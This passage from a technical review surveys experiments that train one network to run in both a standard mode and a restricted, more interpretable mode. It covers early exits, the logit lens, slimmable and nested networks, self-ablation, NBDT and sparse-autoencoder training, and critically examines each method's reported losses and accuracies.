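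Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, found the same drift in Pythia, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. The outputs of its middle layers became less similar to the final output as training went on. They also report that newer models are generally less suited to early exit, with exceptions. On MMLU, even a stopping rule given each layer's actual similarity to the final output could skip only 4.7% of Llama 2 7B's computation, and 0.2% of Llama 3 8B's, without losing more than about five points. The figure for OpenAI's newer gpt-oss-20b was 7.3%. Larger models generally did better. None of these models had exit training, so the results indicate how much a developer would have to change but don't show whether the change would succeed.

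In other experiments, adding exits late worked better. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) studied versions of Google's Gemma that run the same block of layers several times, with an exit after each repetition. Training the exits while converting the models to this form made the final output significantly worse, even with small weights on the earlier outputs. Adding the exits after the conversion, with small weights, distillation and 15 billion new tokens, preserved the quality of the final output. Because each repetition uses the same layers, these models share more between modes than an ordinary multi-exit network does. This makes them more like a twin and may explain why joint training hurt them.

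Training exits is practical at scale. *EE-LLM* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for training large multi-exit models and reports negligible extra computation. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes the Ouro models, which repeat a stack of layers and have a loss after each repetition. They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on about 7.7 trillion tokens. Measuring the effect of the extra losses would require a matching model trained only on the last repetition's output.

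*N-vium* (Lorenc, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) did use baselines with the same number of parameters and the same training text. The model gives each exit a probability of producing the next token, and training minimizes the loss of the resulting mixture of predictions. With 226 million parameters, the four-exit model had a perplexity of 18.2, compared with 18.9 for the baseline, an improvement of about 0.04 nats. At 1.5 billion parameters, it was 57.9% faster with no increase in perplexity.

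This is encouraging for multi-exit models, but it isn't direct evidence for a twin. The mixture had a much lower perplexity than any single exit, including the last, so the improvement could come from combining several predictions rather than from a better standard mode. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) found a related problem in models that repeat their layers. After training on a mixture, using only the last repetition's state raised the loss by about 0.2 bits per byte, even though every repetition had run. Models trained with a separate loss for each repetition didn't have this problem, which is another reason to give each mode of a twin its own loss.

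### Exits and the logit lens

An exit loss has one direct connection to interpretability, through a technique called the logit lens. A language model's output head multiplies the last layer's activations by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an intermediate layer:

logits = W_U·h

Here h is the vector of activations after that layer and W_U is the output matrix. The model would predict the token with the highest score if it stopped there. Running the lens after each layer shows, for example, that the eventual answer enters the top 20 at layer 6 and ranks first only at the end. Elhoushi and colleagues point out that reading a layer this way is equivalent to exiting there.

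In an ordinary model these readings can be poor, because training never required intermediate activations to suit the output head. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in two models, the top reading was often the input token in more than half the layers. Even where the lens works, it systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the lens reveals almost nothing about the final token in the early layers of two 32-billion-parameter models, while a different readout ranked that token first about 20% of the time from the first layer.

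Intermediate layers often contain information about the model's final prediction in a form that the standard head can't decode. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), the standard head applied after block 15 of Mistral 7B agreed with the full model's top token 5.5% of the time. Training a separate head for that block raised agreement to 30.2%. Fine-tuning the model with an exit loss added 0.2%, but on 32 samples, which is too few to show what such training can do.

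The tuned lens similarly trains a small translator for each layer and leaves the model unchanged. The plain lens may miss predictions that the model has formed, but a trained translator may find predictions that the model never made, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) discusses. An exit loss instead changes the model so that the plain lens works, which makes the reading a real output of the restricted mode.

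However, the later layers may not use that output. If layer 16 and the last layer of an exit-trained model both rank "Paris" first, the later layers may have built on the earlier prediction or worked out the answer again from other activations. The exit loss is the same in both cases. Barez and colleagues note that the logit lens is correlational rather than causal in general, and this remains true after exit training.

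*FlexEE* (Xie, Li and Kang, 2026) comes closest to a test. It applies the shared output head to the layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with and without exit training. After exit training, the intermediate predictions were much more confident and had much lower perplexity, while the last layer barely changed. This shows that the readings became better predictions of the text, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the experiment used the LayerSkip models.

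No published study appears to have tested whether exit training makes the logit lens a better guide to how the full model reaches its answer. An experiment could alter an exit-trained model's prediction at an intermediate layer and check whether the final output changes to match more reliably than in an ordinary model of the same size.

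## Experiments on width: slimmable and nested networks

A layer's width is the number of units in it. A slimmable network can run with all its units or with only the first part of each layer, using the same weights. This is more like a twin than stopping early is, because every layer runs in both modes and the narrow mode works by leaving out units. However, the narrow mode leaves out the same units on every input. In the original eight-unit layer, a quarter-width pass always keeps units 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1.3 on this input. The pass that keeps the two largest activations uses units 1 and 4 on this input and may use others on the next.

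### Slimmable networks

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Slimmable Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers that run at several widths, typically a quarter, half, three quarters and all of each layer's channels. (A channel is a unit that applies the same weights at every position in the image.) The joint loss counts every width equally. Each training step runs the network at every width in turn on the same batch of images, adds up the gradients, and updates the weights once. For the small classifier MobileNet v1, the four passes take about 1.9 times as much computation as the full-width pass alone.

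In the first attempt, training went smoothly, but accuracy on new ImageNet images was about 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories. Yu and colleagues blamed batch normalization, which subtracts a mean from each channel's values and divides by a standard deviation. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. Afterwards, the network uses running averages stored during training, which the first attempt had pooled across widths.

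Suppose a channel adds up 64 independent contributions, each with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04. At full width, the sum has a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.56. With only 16 contributions at quarter width, the mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64. Averaging these statistics across the two widths gives a stored mean of about 4.0 and a stored variance of about 1.6. A typical quarter-width sum of 1.6 should normalize to 0 but instead becomes (1.6 − 4.0)/√1.6, or about −1.9. A ReLU then sets it to zero, along with nearly every other value this channel takes at quarter width. At full width, the error is equally large but positive.

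The remedy was private normalization, which gives each width its own means, variances, and learned scale and shift. It does the same job as the private offset in the one-weight example. Normalization accounts for less than 1% of the parameters in each full-width network. Most of the benefit came from the private means and variances. When the widths of MobileNet v1 shared the scale and shift, error rates rose by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

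With private normalization, the shared networks had error rates on ImageNet close to those of standalone networks. Each cell lists the standalone network's percentage error first and the shared network's second.

| Network | Full width | Narrowest width |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 29.1 → 28.5 | 50.2 → 46.9 |
| MobileNet v2 | 28.2 → 29.5 | 39.7 → 40.3 |
| ShuffleNet | 26.3 → 28.7 | 43.2 → 42.7 |
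| ResNet-50 | 23.9 → 24.0 | 36.2 → 35.0 |

At full width, sharing weights appears to help one network, hurt two and make almost no difference to the fourth. But most of the baselines come from other papers. When Yu and colleagues trained a standalone ShuffleNet themselves, its error was 28.2%, and against that baseline sharing increases the error by 0.5 points instead of 2.4. Their own versions of the other three full-width networks came within about 0.5 points of the published results, so differences of that size mean little. Sharing most clearly hurt MobileNet v2, whose error rose by 1.3 points. Adding more widths did not increase the full-width error, which was 28.4% for a MobileNet v1 with eight widths.

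Yu and colleagues also tried training the widths one after another. They trained a MobileNet v2 at 0.35 of full width, froze it, added channels to reach half width, and trained only the new weights. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 61.0%, whereas a half-width network trained on its own reached 65.4%. Freezing the first network wasted most of the added capacity, because the old weights couldn't adapt to the new channels. The same problem could affect a twin built by training a readable network first and then adding capacity around it.

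### The sandwich rule and in-place distillation

Yu and Huang (2019), in *Universally Slimmable Networks and Improved Training Techniques*, trained networks to run at any width between a quarter and full. Under their "sandwich rule", each step trains the narrowest width, the widest and usually two random ones in between, because no step can cover every width. They also computed the normalization statistics for each width after training instead of storing them during it, and 1,000 images were enough. This supports the diagnosis of the earlier failure, since one set of weights can evidently work at many widths once the statistics are right.

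Adding a channel doesn't always bring a partial sum closer to the full sum. In the eight-unit layer, the first four units already give the full score of 2.1, and adding the fifth moves it to 2.4. The argument for the sandwich rule, that the narrowest and widest modes bound the performance of the rest, depends on every added channel bringing the sum closer. The case for the rule therefore rests on experiments. The table shows MobileNet v1's percentage error after training with three widths per step.

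| Widths in each step | Quarter width | Full width |
|---|---|---|
| Three random | 55.9 | 30.1 |
| Narrowest and two random | 46.2 | 31.3 |
| Widest and two random | 58.4 | 28.3 |
| Narrowest, widest and one random | 46.6 | 28.2 |

The narrowest and widest modes each did much better when they were trained at every step. When the widest mode was already trained at every step, adding the narrowest to every step did not hurt the widest. A developer training one network to run in both standard and interpretable modes therefore has good reason to train both at every step, instead of picking one at random, if there is enough compute for two passes per step.

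In-place distillation trains the widest mode on the true labels and uses its output probabilities as targets for the narrower modes in the same step. If the widest mode gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for "husky" and 0.25 for "wolf", the narrower modes train to match both probabilities, which carry more information than the label "husky" alone. The method treats these targets as fixed, so the narrower modes' losses do not directly train the widest mode to produce outputs that are easier to match. Those losses still change the weights that the widest mode shares with the narrower ones.

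With both techniques, MobileNet v1 had an error of 28.2% at full width and 44.3% at quarter width, compared with 29.1% and 50.2% for standalone networks. MobileNet v2's error was 0.3 points higher than a standalone network's at full width and 1.9 points lower at its narrowest. Yu and Huang also tried combining the true labels with the widest mode's predictions as targets for the narrower modes, but the results were worse.

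Neither an ordinary network nor one trained at four fixed widths worked well at widths it wasn't trained at, even with recomputed normalization statistics. A twin trained with exactly 8 active units per layer might similarly fail with 12, so including the smallest number in training may not be enough if people want to adjust the number of active units.

### Can the smaller network regularize the larger one?

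Nath, Kushagra and Yang (2020), in *Adjoined Networks*, claim that a smaller network sharing weights with a larger one can improve the larger one. They train an image classifier together with a version that keeps only the first half, quarter or smaller fraction of the channels in most layers. If p and q are the probabilities from the larger and smaller networks, and y is the correct label, the loss is

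L = −log p_y + λ(t)·Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two outputs are identical. Its weight λ(t) rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of training because the larger network's early predictions are unreliable. Unlike in-place distillation, this loss also backpropagates the second term through p, so it directly pushes the larger network toward answers the smaller one can match.

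Nath and colleagues derive what this term does to a shared weight θ. When the two outputs are close, the curvature of the KL divergence with respect to θ is approximately

Σᵢ pᵢ·(∂log pᵢ/∂θ − ∂log qᵢ/∂θ)²

The penalty for changing a weight is therefore small if the change affects both outputs in the same way and large if it affects them differently. This is useful for a twin, whose two modes are meant to respond alike.

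The experiments support the claim only in part. On CIFAR-100, three larger networks gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points of accuracy. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9% with a half-width partner but fell to 75.8% with a quarter-width one. Nath and colleagues describe the improvement as a consistent trend, but the quarter-width result contradicts this. Dropout and early exits also helped more on small data sets, which suggests that the smaller network mainly reduces overfitting.

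### MatFormer and its baseline

*MatFormer* (2024) applied nesting to transformers, and some released on-device models use its method. The method varies only the number of hidden units in the feed-forward layers. Each training step runs one randomly chosen size.

MatFormer was originally compared with separate models that split the steps of a single training run. With five sizes, each standalone model gets about a fifth of the steps. This comparison suits a developer who has a fixed training budget and needs five models, but it makes sharing look much better than a comparison with fully trained baselines does. *ShellElastic* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports both comparisons. In its version of MatFormer, which has about 280 million parameters at full size, the largest mode's loss was 0.21 nats lower than that of a standalone model trained for a fifth of the steps, but 0.12 nats higher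 than that of one trained for all the steps.

### ShellElastic's core and shells

ShellElastic is a transformer whose activations form a core followed by several shells. The core reads only itself. Each shell reads the core, the earlier shells and itself, but never a later shell. With one shell, a layer's linear step is

core′ = A·core
shell′ = B·core + C·shell

An ordinary slimmable network would also have a term D·shell in the first line, so switching on the extra units would change the core's activations. Without that term, the core computes exactly the same activations whether or not the shell runs. This holds through every layer because normalization acts separately on each group and attention heads don't cross group boundaries. One full pass therefore contains the activations of every narrower network, and training all the widths takes little more computation than training the widest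 alone.

In the smallest experiment, the core has 512 dimensions and each of four shells adds 128, giving five networks with 119 to 280 million parameters. Each width has its own output head, and the heads of the four narrower widths add about 142 million parameters during training, half as many as the widest network has. But sharing one head among all widths raised the widest network's loss by only 0.005 nats, so the extra parameters don't explain the good results.

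Jin and colleagues compared ShellElastic with standalone models, MatFormer and a slimmable transformer at three scales. At each scale, the networks had nearly equal parameter counts, and all standalone models trained for the full number of steps. The table gives the widest network's loss in nats on held-out web text, with the increase over the standalone baseline in brackets.

| Parameters | Standalone | ShellElastic | Slimmable transformer | MatFormer |
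|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 3.191 | 3.240 (0.049) | 3.290 (0.099) | 3.314 (0.123) |
| 910 million | 2.870 | 2.925 (0.055) | 2.948 (0.078) | 2.963 (0.093) |
| 1.7 billion | 2.767 | 2.796 (0.029) | 2.833 (0.066) | 2.838 (0.071) |

ShellElastic's increases correspond to 3 to 6% higher perplexity. At the middle scale, the 912-million-parameter ShellElastic network did about as well as a standalone network with 612 million parameters. At the largest scale, the 1.70-billion-parameter network nearly matched a standalone one with 1.39 billion. A developer would therefore give up a fifth to a third of the model's effective size to get the other modes.

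The smaller gap at 1.7 billion parameters is encouraging but doesn't establish that the gap shrinks with size, because that experiment also used twice as much text as the middle-sized one and much wider feed-forward layers, and it had only one run per method. On 13 downstream tasks, the widest ShellElastic network was within 0.2 points of the standalone network at the two smaller scales but 1.6 points behind at the largest.

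### Why the widest network falls short

At least three things could raise the widest network's loss. It may get fewer updates, its architecture may be weaker, or training the narrower networks may move the shared weights away from values that work well for it. Experiments at the smallest scale help separate these effects.

Fewer updates have a large effect. When Jin and colleagues trained ShellElastic on one random width per step, the widest network's loss rose by 0.095 nats to 3.336, slightly worse than MatFormer's 3.314 under the same schedule. ShellElastic's advantage over MatFormer at this scale therefore seems to come from training all the widths at every step, which its architecture can do with little compute. Training the widest network at every step, as the sandwich rule does, was enough for it to do as well as when every step included all five widths, but the loss of some intermediate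 widths rose by up to 0.024 nats.

Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of sharing weights. They stopped the gradients of the narrower networks' losses from reaching the shared layers, so these losses trained only the narrower networks' own output heads and final normalization. This made the widest network, in effect, a standalone baseline with the core-and-shell architecture. Its loss was 3.226, which is 0.035 nats worse than the ordinary standalone network and 0.014 nats better than the usual ShellElastic network.

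About 0.014 of the 0.049 nats therefore comes from sharing and 0.035 from the architecture. The second figure includes the effect of having about 3% fewer parameters and differently shaped layers. This split is based on one run, but results from repeated runs differed by no more than about 0.003 nats, so the 0.014 is unlikely to be noise. The 0.014 nats, equivalent to 1.4% higher perplexity, is the figure most relevant to a twin, because a twin's standard mode can keep all its connections.

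The drop in performance from sharing parameters also depends on how heavily the joint loss weights the restricted modes. The first row below is the run with blocked gradients, and the third is the default.

| Weight on the four narrower networks | Widest network's loss | Increase due to sharing | Narrowest network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% in the shared layers | 3.226 | – | 3.929 |
| 40% | 3.237 | 0.011 | 3.424 |
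| 50% | 3.240 | 0.014 | 3.409 |
| 67% | 3.249 | 0.023 | 3.396 |
| 80% | 3.252 | 0.026 | 3.389 |

The narrowest network was about half a nat worse when the shared layers did not adapt to it. Most of the improvement from letting them adapt had already appeared at a weight of 40%. Raising the weight to 80% improved the narrowest network by another 0.035 nats and made the widest 0.015 nats worse. In this range, the harm to the widest network grows more nearly in proportion to λ than to λ². No run used a small enough λ to test the prediction that the harm is proportional to λ² when λ is small.

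A twin has only one restricted mode, so all the remaining loss weight can go to that mode. When Jin and colleagues kept half the loss weight on the widest network but moved much of the rest to the narrowest, the narrowest came within 0.011 nats of its standalone baseline, and the widest got only another 0.001 nats worse.

In one variant, shrinking the core from 512 dimensions to 128 barely affected the widest network, because a wide first shell made up the difference. The widest network's loss was 3.241, but the core alone had only 17 million parameters and a loss of 4.115. A twin's standard mode might similarly lose little from sharing weights with a very restricted interpretable mode, but the interpretable mode could be too weak to use.

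### Making the modes learn from each other

Jin and colleagues also tested in-place distillation, which adds a KL divergence that pulls each narrower network's predictions toward the widest network's. This lowered the narrowest network's loss by up to 0.034 nats and raised the widest's by up to 0.008, much like giving the narrow mode more weight. Average downstream accuracy barely changed. Each training step took more than twice as long, because the method compares probabilities over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The extra computation that Yu and Huang found negligible for image classifiers can therefore be substantial for language models.

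Another variant was designed to make each shell learn only a correction to the prediction of the network inside it. It blocked the gradient of each width's loss from reaching the final activations of the narrower groups. This would be attractive for interpretability, since the full answer would be a core prediction plus a series of corrections. But it raised the widest network's loss by 0.071 nats, five times the increase from ordinary sharing. Blocking only part of this gradient was much less harmful.

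### Differences on individual tokens

The narrower networks often predict individual tokens better than the widest one, which average losses don't show. Each of the four narrower networks gave the actual next token a higher probability than the widest did on between 39% and 47% of held-out tokens. The figure was 39% for the narrowest, although its average loss was 0.168 nats higher than the widest network's. On 71% of tokens, at least one of the four gave the actual next token a higher probability. This share is larger because a token counts if any one of the four did better.

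Picking the best network for each token in hindsight would lower the loss by 0.19 nats. Jin and colleagues found no way to get this benefit without hindsight. Choosing the most confident network raised the loss, and a small network trained to choose among the widths settled on the widest within 50 steps.

These figures show that a twin's restricted mode doesn't just lose a little accuracy on every answer compared with the standard mode. They don't measure agreement, since two networks can both rank the right token first but give it different probabilities. Averaging predictions gives some indirect evidence that nested networks are alike. Averaging two separately trained widest networks lowered the loss by 0.056 nats, but no fixed average of one model's five widths gave a meaningful improvement. Jin and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement partly to the widths sharing most of their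 computation and partly to the narrower networks being weaker.

### Equal blocks and nested ranks

*Fully Nested Transformers* (2026) introduced StairFormer, which also computes each smaller network's activations in one full pass but uses blocks of equal width. Jin and colleagues report that, in that paper's experiments, StairFormer trailed ordinary models of the same size at every budget but offered a wider range of usable sizes than MatFormer. In Jin and colleagues' own comparison, StairFormer's widest network had a loss of 3.295, 0.055 nats above ShellElastic's and 0.104 above the standalone baseline's.

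StairFormer also differs in its normalization and its shared output head, but making similar changes to ShellElastic one at a time raised the widest network's loss by only 0.001 and 0.005 nats. Most of the difference probably comes from how the blocks divide the network. StairFormer's five equal blocks keep 60% of the possible connections in each weight matrix, while ShellElastic's wide core and thin shells keep 66%. Where the connections are missing may also matter.

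Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Sub-Space Networks for Large Language Models*, keep the number of units fixed and nest the rank of each weight matrix. They write the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W_r = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_r a_r

Each row aᵢ computes one combination of the inputs, and the matching column bᵢ adds the result to the output in one direction. A pass that uses fewer parts takes less compute. The layer's input and output sizes stay the same, so this method can convert a trained model without changing its other layers. The conversion consists of a standard factorization of the existing weights, followed by fine-tuning.

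Each training step runs the highest rank and one random lower rank. The method learns a weight for each rank's loss by minimizing e^(−s)·L + s, where L is the loss and s is a trainable number. For a fixed L, the best weight e^(−s) is 1/L. If the highest rank has a loss of 0.4 and a lower one 0.8, their weights settle near 2.5 and 1.25. The rank with the lower loss therefore gets more weight, which helps protect the full network's performance.

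On a small classifier of precomputed image features, even a plain sum of the two losses worked well. Compared with training only the highest rank, it raised average accuracy at the lower trained ranks from 48% to 79% and accuracy at the highest rank from 87% to 88%. Accuracy at ranks that never appeared in training rose from 57% to 81%, a better result than slimmable networks achieved at untrained widths. Adding a penalty on the squared difference between the two outputs reduced accuracy at the lower trained ranks to 64%, so forcing two modes to agree can reduce accuracy even when both are learning the same task.

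Rauba and van der Schaar also converted Pythia-2.8B and fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Halving the computation reduced accuracy by 5 points. This result comes from a single three-way classification task, so it is weak evidence of how well a converted model would predict text in general.

### What carries over to an interpretable mode

These experiments suggest that a twin's standard mode has a reasonable chance of staying close to its baseline, provided that every step trains it. The gap may still be larger than the 0.014 nats measured in ShellElastic if the restricted pass keeps only the K largest activations. ShellElastic's core does the same computation in every mode, so the narrow and wide losses train it on the same activations. Removing all but the largest activations in one layer changes the input to every later layer, so the restricted mode needs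 its own full-depth pass, and the best weights for the two losses may be quite different.

In ShellElastic, an explanation of how the core computes its activations remains true when the shells are running. Ordinary slimmable networks don't guarantee this. Yu and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated one channel of MobileNet v1 at different widths. The channel responded mainly to white at quarter width and mainly to yellow at full width, so a label based on the narrow mode would have been slightly wrong for the wide one. The normalization parameters also differed more between widths in deeper layers, which suggests that other channels change roles too.

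But explaining the core would not explain the wide network's answer, because the shells may do much of the computation. The shells take input from the core, so they can build on its results, but the published experiments don't measure how much they use those results.

Engineers chose all these restrictions to save computation or memory, and no result here shows that a narrow sub-network is easier to understand. It has fewer units, but that encourages superposition, which could make each unit harder to interpret. A low-rank layer has a similar problem, since each of its few directions can mix thousands of units. None of these papers tried making the core wide but sparsely active, which might avoid this problem while keeping the core's computation identical in both modes.

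## Direct tests with an interpretable second pass

Very few experiments train an ordinary pass together with one that is restricted to make it easier to interpret. The closest to the proposal is the self-ablating transformer by Ferrao and colleagues. They trained a model of about 3 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic stories in simple English, and used the interpretable pass as a regularizer.

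### Two streams over the same weights

Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position in the text. Ablating a unit means setting its activation to zero. During training, a self-ablating transformer keeps two residual streams and runs the same weights on both. All units contribute to the clean stream, but only the k most relevant ones contribute to the ablated stream.

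Learned gates decide which units are relevant, both among the neurons and in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. If unit i has activation aᵢ and relevance score sᵢ, then

gᵢ = 1 if sᵢ is among the k largest scores, and 0 otherwise
ablated activation = gᵢ·aᵢ

The gates switch abruptly, as rounding does, so training uses the straight-through estimator. The total loss is the sum of the two cross-entropy losses:

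L = L_clean + L_ablated

This corresponds to λ = 0.5 in a joint loss whose weights add up to one. After training, Ferrao and colleagues drop the gates and the ablated stream, which leaves an ordinary transformer.

Choosing units by a learned score can keep a unit that matters to the output even when its activation is not among the largest. In the version of the eight-unit layer where unit 8 has an outgoing weight of −30, the full score is −1.0, and keeping the two largest activations gives 2.3. A gate that has learned how much unit 8 matters could keep units 1 and 8 instead and get −1.5. But the gates are private parameters with their own computation, so someone who wants to know why the ablated stream used unit 8 also has to understand that unit's relevance score.

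### What self-ablation gained and lost

Ferrao and colleagues compared self-ablating models, trained with different values of k, with an ordinary baseline.

| Measure | Baseline | Self-ablating models |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the circuit for one task | 79 | as few as 30 |
| Active sparse-autoencoder features | 7.22 | 4.01 |
| Mean neuron-explanation score | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Perplexity | 5.73 | 6.47 to 6.97 |

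The first three measures suggest that the finished network became easier to read. The circuit lost up to 62% of its connections, which makes it much easier to draw and check. The number of active autoencoder features also fell, but this means little without the reconstruction error, since an autoencoder can use fewer features by reconstructing the activations less accurately. The neuron-explanation score measures how well a written description of a neuron predicts when it activates. It improved only slightly, so most neurons were probably still hard to describe.

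Perplexity rose by 13% to 22%, or 0.12 to 0.20 nats, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that the method works "without compromising language modelling performance". For comparison, the widest ShellElastic networks were at most 0.055 nats worse than their standalone baselines. In the experiment that isolated the effect of sharing weights, sharing accounted for only about 0.014 nats of that gap.

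It is hard to say how much of the increase comes from the second loss, because the paper doesn't state whether the baseline had equal training or how many random seeds were used. The results also don't vary smoothly with k. If a smaller k steadily produced smaller circuits and higher perplexity, results at neighbouring values of k would partly confirm one another. Without such a trend or repeated runs, a difference between two values of k could be chance.

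The higher perplexity also makes the gains in readability harder to interpret. A weaker model may have a smaller circuit because it has learned a cruder way of doing the task. Ruling this out would require comparing the self-ablating model with an ordinary model of equal loss. The ordinary model could be narrower, or its training could be stopped early, as in the toy-model experiments with dropout.

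Ferrao and colleagues don't report the perplexity of the ablated stream. This matters little if the stream is only a regularizer, but without that figure, the closest test of the proposal can't show whether the restricted pass could be used in deployment.

They also found, to their surprise, that overall sparsity decreased. They take this to mean that self-ablation makes units more specialized instead of making most of them inactive. This is encouraging for using self-ablation as a regularizer, because the clean pass changed even though its own loss didn't require it to. It is less encouraging for anyone who hoped to learn about the clean stream by studying the ablated one. If the clean pass spreads its activity more widely, the k selected units may account for less of it.

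The increase in perplexity might be smaller in larger models. The error from 4-bit rounding is inversely proportional to the number of weights raised to the power 0.219, so with the same training text it would be about 2.7 times smaller in a model with 300 million parameters than in one with 3 million. If the harm from self-ablation followed the same rule, it would fall from 0.12 to 0.20 nats to about 0.04 to 0.07. But that rule describes the loss of a restricted pass, and nobody has measured how the harm to a clean pass changes with model size.

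### A decision tree made from the last layer

An older experiment with image classifiers did measure both modes. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) runs the last layer of a network either in the usual way or as a decision tree. The layer has one row of weights for each class, and a class's score is the dot product of its row and the image's features. *NBDT* groups classes with similar rows into a tree and gives each branch the average of the rows below it, so the tree uses the same weights as the ordinary layer.

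Suppose the scores are 3.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog, 3.2 for plane and 0 for truck. The ordinary layer picks plane. In the tree, the animal branch scores 2.5 and the vehicle branch 1.6, which gives probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29. Cat has a probability of 0.73 within the animal branch, for a total of 0.71 × 0.73, or about 0.52. Plane has a probability of 0.96 within the vehicle branch, for a total of about 0.28. The tree picks cat, and a person can see that it first decided on an animal. The two modes can therefore disagree even though they share every weight and receive the same features.

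Training adds the tree's cross-entropy loss to the ordinary one. The weight on the tree's loss starts at zero, because the class rows mean little early in training, and rises as the weight on the ordinary loss falls. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an ordinary network and of both modes of a jointly trained one.

| Network and data | Ordinary network | Shared, standard mode | Shared, tree mode |
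|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.92 | 76.96 | 77.09 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 64.13 | 66.55 | 64.23 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.09 | 82.87 | 82.97 |
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 67.65 | 68.51 | 67.72 |

Both modes matched or beat the ordinary network in all four cases. This required the second loss. Without it, the tree mode of ResNet-18 scored only 61.93% on CIFAR-100 and 45.51% on TinyImageNet. The schedule also mattered, since a constant weight on the tree's loss gave 74.92% on CIFAR-100, below the ordinary network.

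Wan and colleagues found the standard mode's gains on small data sets, where dropout and early exits also helped. On the much larger ImageNet, they measured only the tree mode, which scored 0.5 points above an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.6 points below an ordinary EfficientNet. These results therefore don't show whether the standard mode would have gained or lost on ImageNet.

The restriction is also very mild, because only the last layer becomes a tree. The features that enter it come from a network as hard to follow as any other, so the tree shows that the network chose animal over vehicle, but not which parts of the image led to that choice. The two modes share all the computation up to the last layer, which probably explains part of the good performance.

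Wan and colleagues are among the few who tested readability on people. In one survey, respondents saw explanations for three images and had to pick the one that the network had misclassified. They were right in 237 of 600 responses with the tree's decisions and in 87 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Wan and colleagues describe this as nearly three times better, but guessing would give about 200. The tree's decisions therefore helped only a little, and the saliency maps seem to have misled people. (The survey left out the tree's final decision, where about 37% of its errors occur.)

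Another survey asked people to classify badly blurred images with the help of two suggestions, one from the tree, shown with its decisions, and one from an ordinary network, shown with a saliency map. Both models were right for only 30% of the images, but people agreed with the tree 52% of the time and with the ordinary network 28% of the time. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust. It looks more like a risk for a twin that people use to review difficult cases, since an explanation that is easy to follow may lead them to accept a wrong answer.

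### Making activations easier for an autoencoder to rewrite

Running a model on activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder is also a restricted pass. The autoencoder's weights are private to that pass, and the two modes share all other weights.

In *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, Lai and Heimersheim trained a small transformer together with autoencoders before and after every block. The transformer had four layers and a width of 64, and it predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Besides the ordinary loss, training penalized each autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activations and the number of features it used. The target was about 10 active features.

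The model can lower the reconstruction penalty without improving the autoencoder. For example, if it halves all its activations, the reconstruction errors shrink too. Lai and Heimersheim therefore divided the error by the size of the activations.

The penalty only encouraged activations that an autoencoder can reconstruct well. The model never ran on the reconstructed activations during training, so this isn't quite a twin. To show that the model's own weights had changed, Lai and Heimersheim discarded the autoencoders from training and fitted new ones to the finished model. They then inserted the new autoencoders and measured how much the model's loss rose.

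Across ten pairs of models, the rise was usually smaller for the model trained with the penalty, at the same number of active features. The penalty helped reliably at most layers but not at layer 3, where it sometimes made the result worse. It also helped when the new autoencoders replaced the activations at every layer at once, the case closest to a fully restricted pass.

The ordinary pass had a slightly lower loss with the penalty than without it, after the same number of training steps at the same learning rate. Lai and Heimersheim suggest that the penalty reduced overfitting, since the model went through its small data set many times. They also note that too strong a penalty raises the ordinary loss. Training the extra autoencoders added considerable computation, so a baseline with equal compute might have reached a lower loss.

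A lower reconstruction error doesn't prove that a model is easier to understand. As Lai and Heimersheim acknowledge, the model could in principle lower this error by combining several concepts into one feature. They saw no sign of this but didn't test for it systematically.

### Adapting a finished model to its autoencoder

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep a finished model and an existing autoencoder unchanged. They add a small trainable correction, called a low-rank adapter, to the model's weight matrices, so a layer that computed Wx now computes Wx + ABx, where A and B are thin matrices with few entries. In their experiments, the adapters had at most 3% as many parameters as the model.

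The adapters are trained so that the model with the autoencoder inserted reproduces the probabilities that the original model gives without it. This resembles in-place distillation, except that the target comes from a frozen model. For autoencoders in Google's Gemma-2 models, training on 15 million tokens removed 30% to 55% of the loss added by inserting the autoencoder, leaving an increase of 0.01 to 0.17 nats.

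Chen and colleagues then measured the adapted model both with and without the autoencoder, so their experiment covers two modes of one set of weights. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after adaptation. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick which of several endings best continues a passage.

| Model and test | Autoencoder inserted | Autoencoder removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, MMLU | 44.2 → 45.8 | 49.3 → 50.0 |
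| Gemma-2 2B, HellaSwag | 50.9 → 52.1 | 55.0 → 56.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, MMLU | 64.2 → 65.7 | 70.0 → 68.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B, HellaSwag | 58.3 → 59.6 | 61.2 → 61.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B, MMLU | 70.9 → 71.3 | 72.1 → 72.7 |
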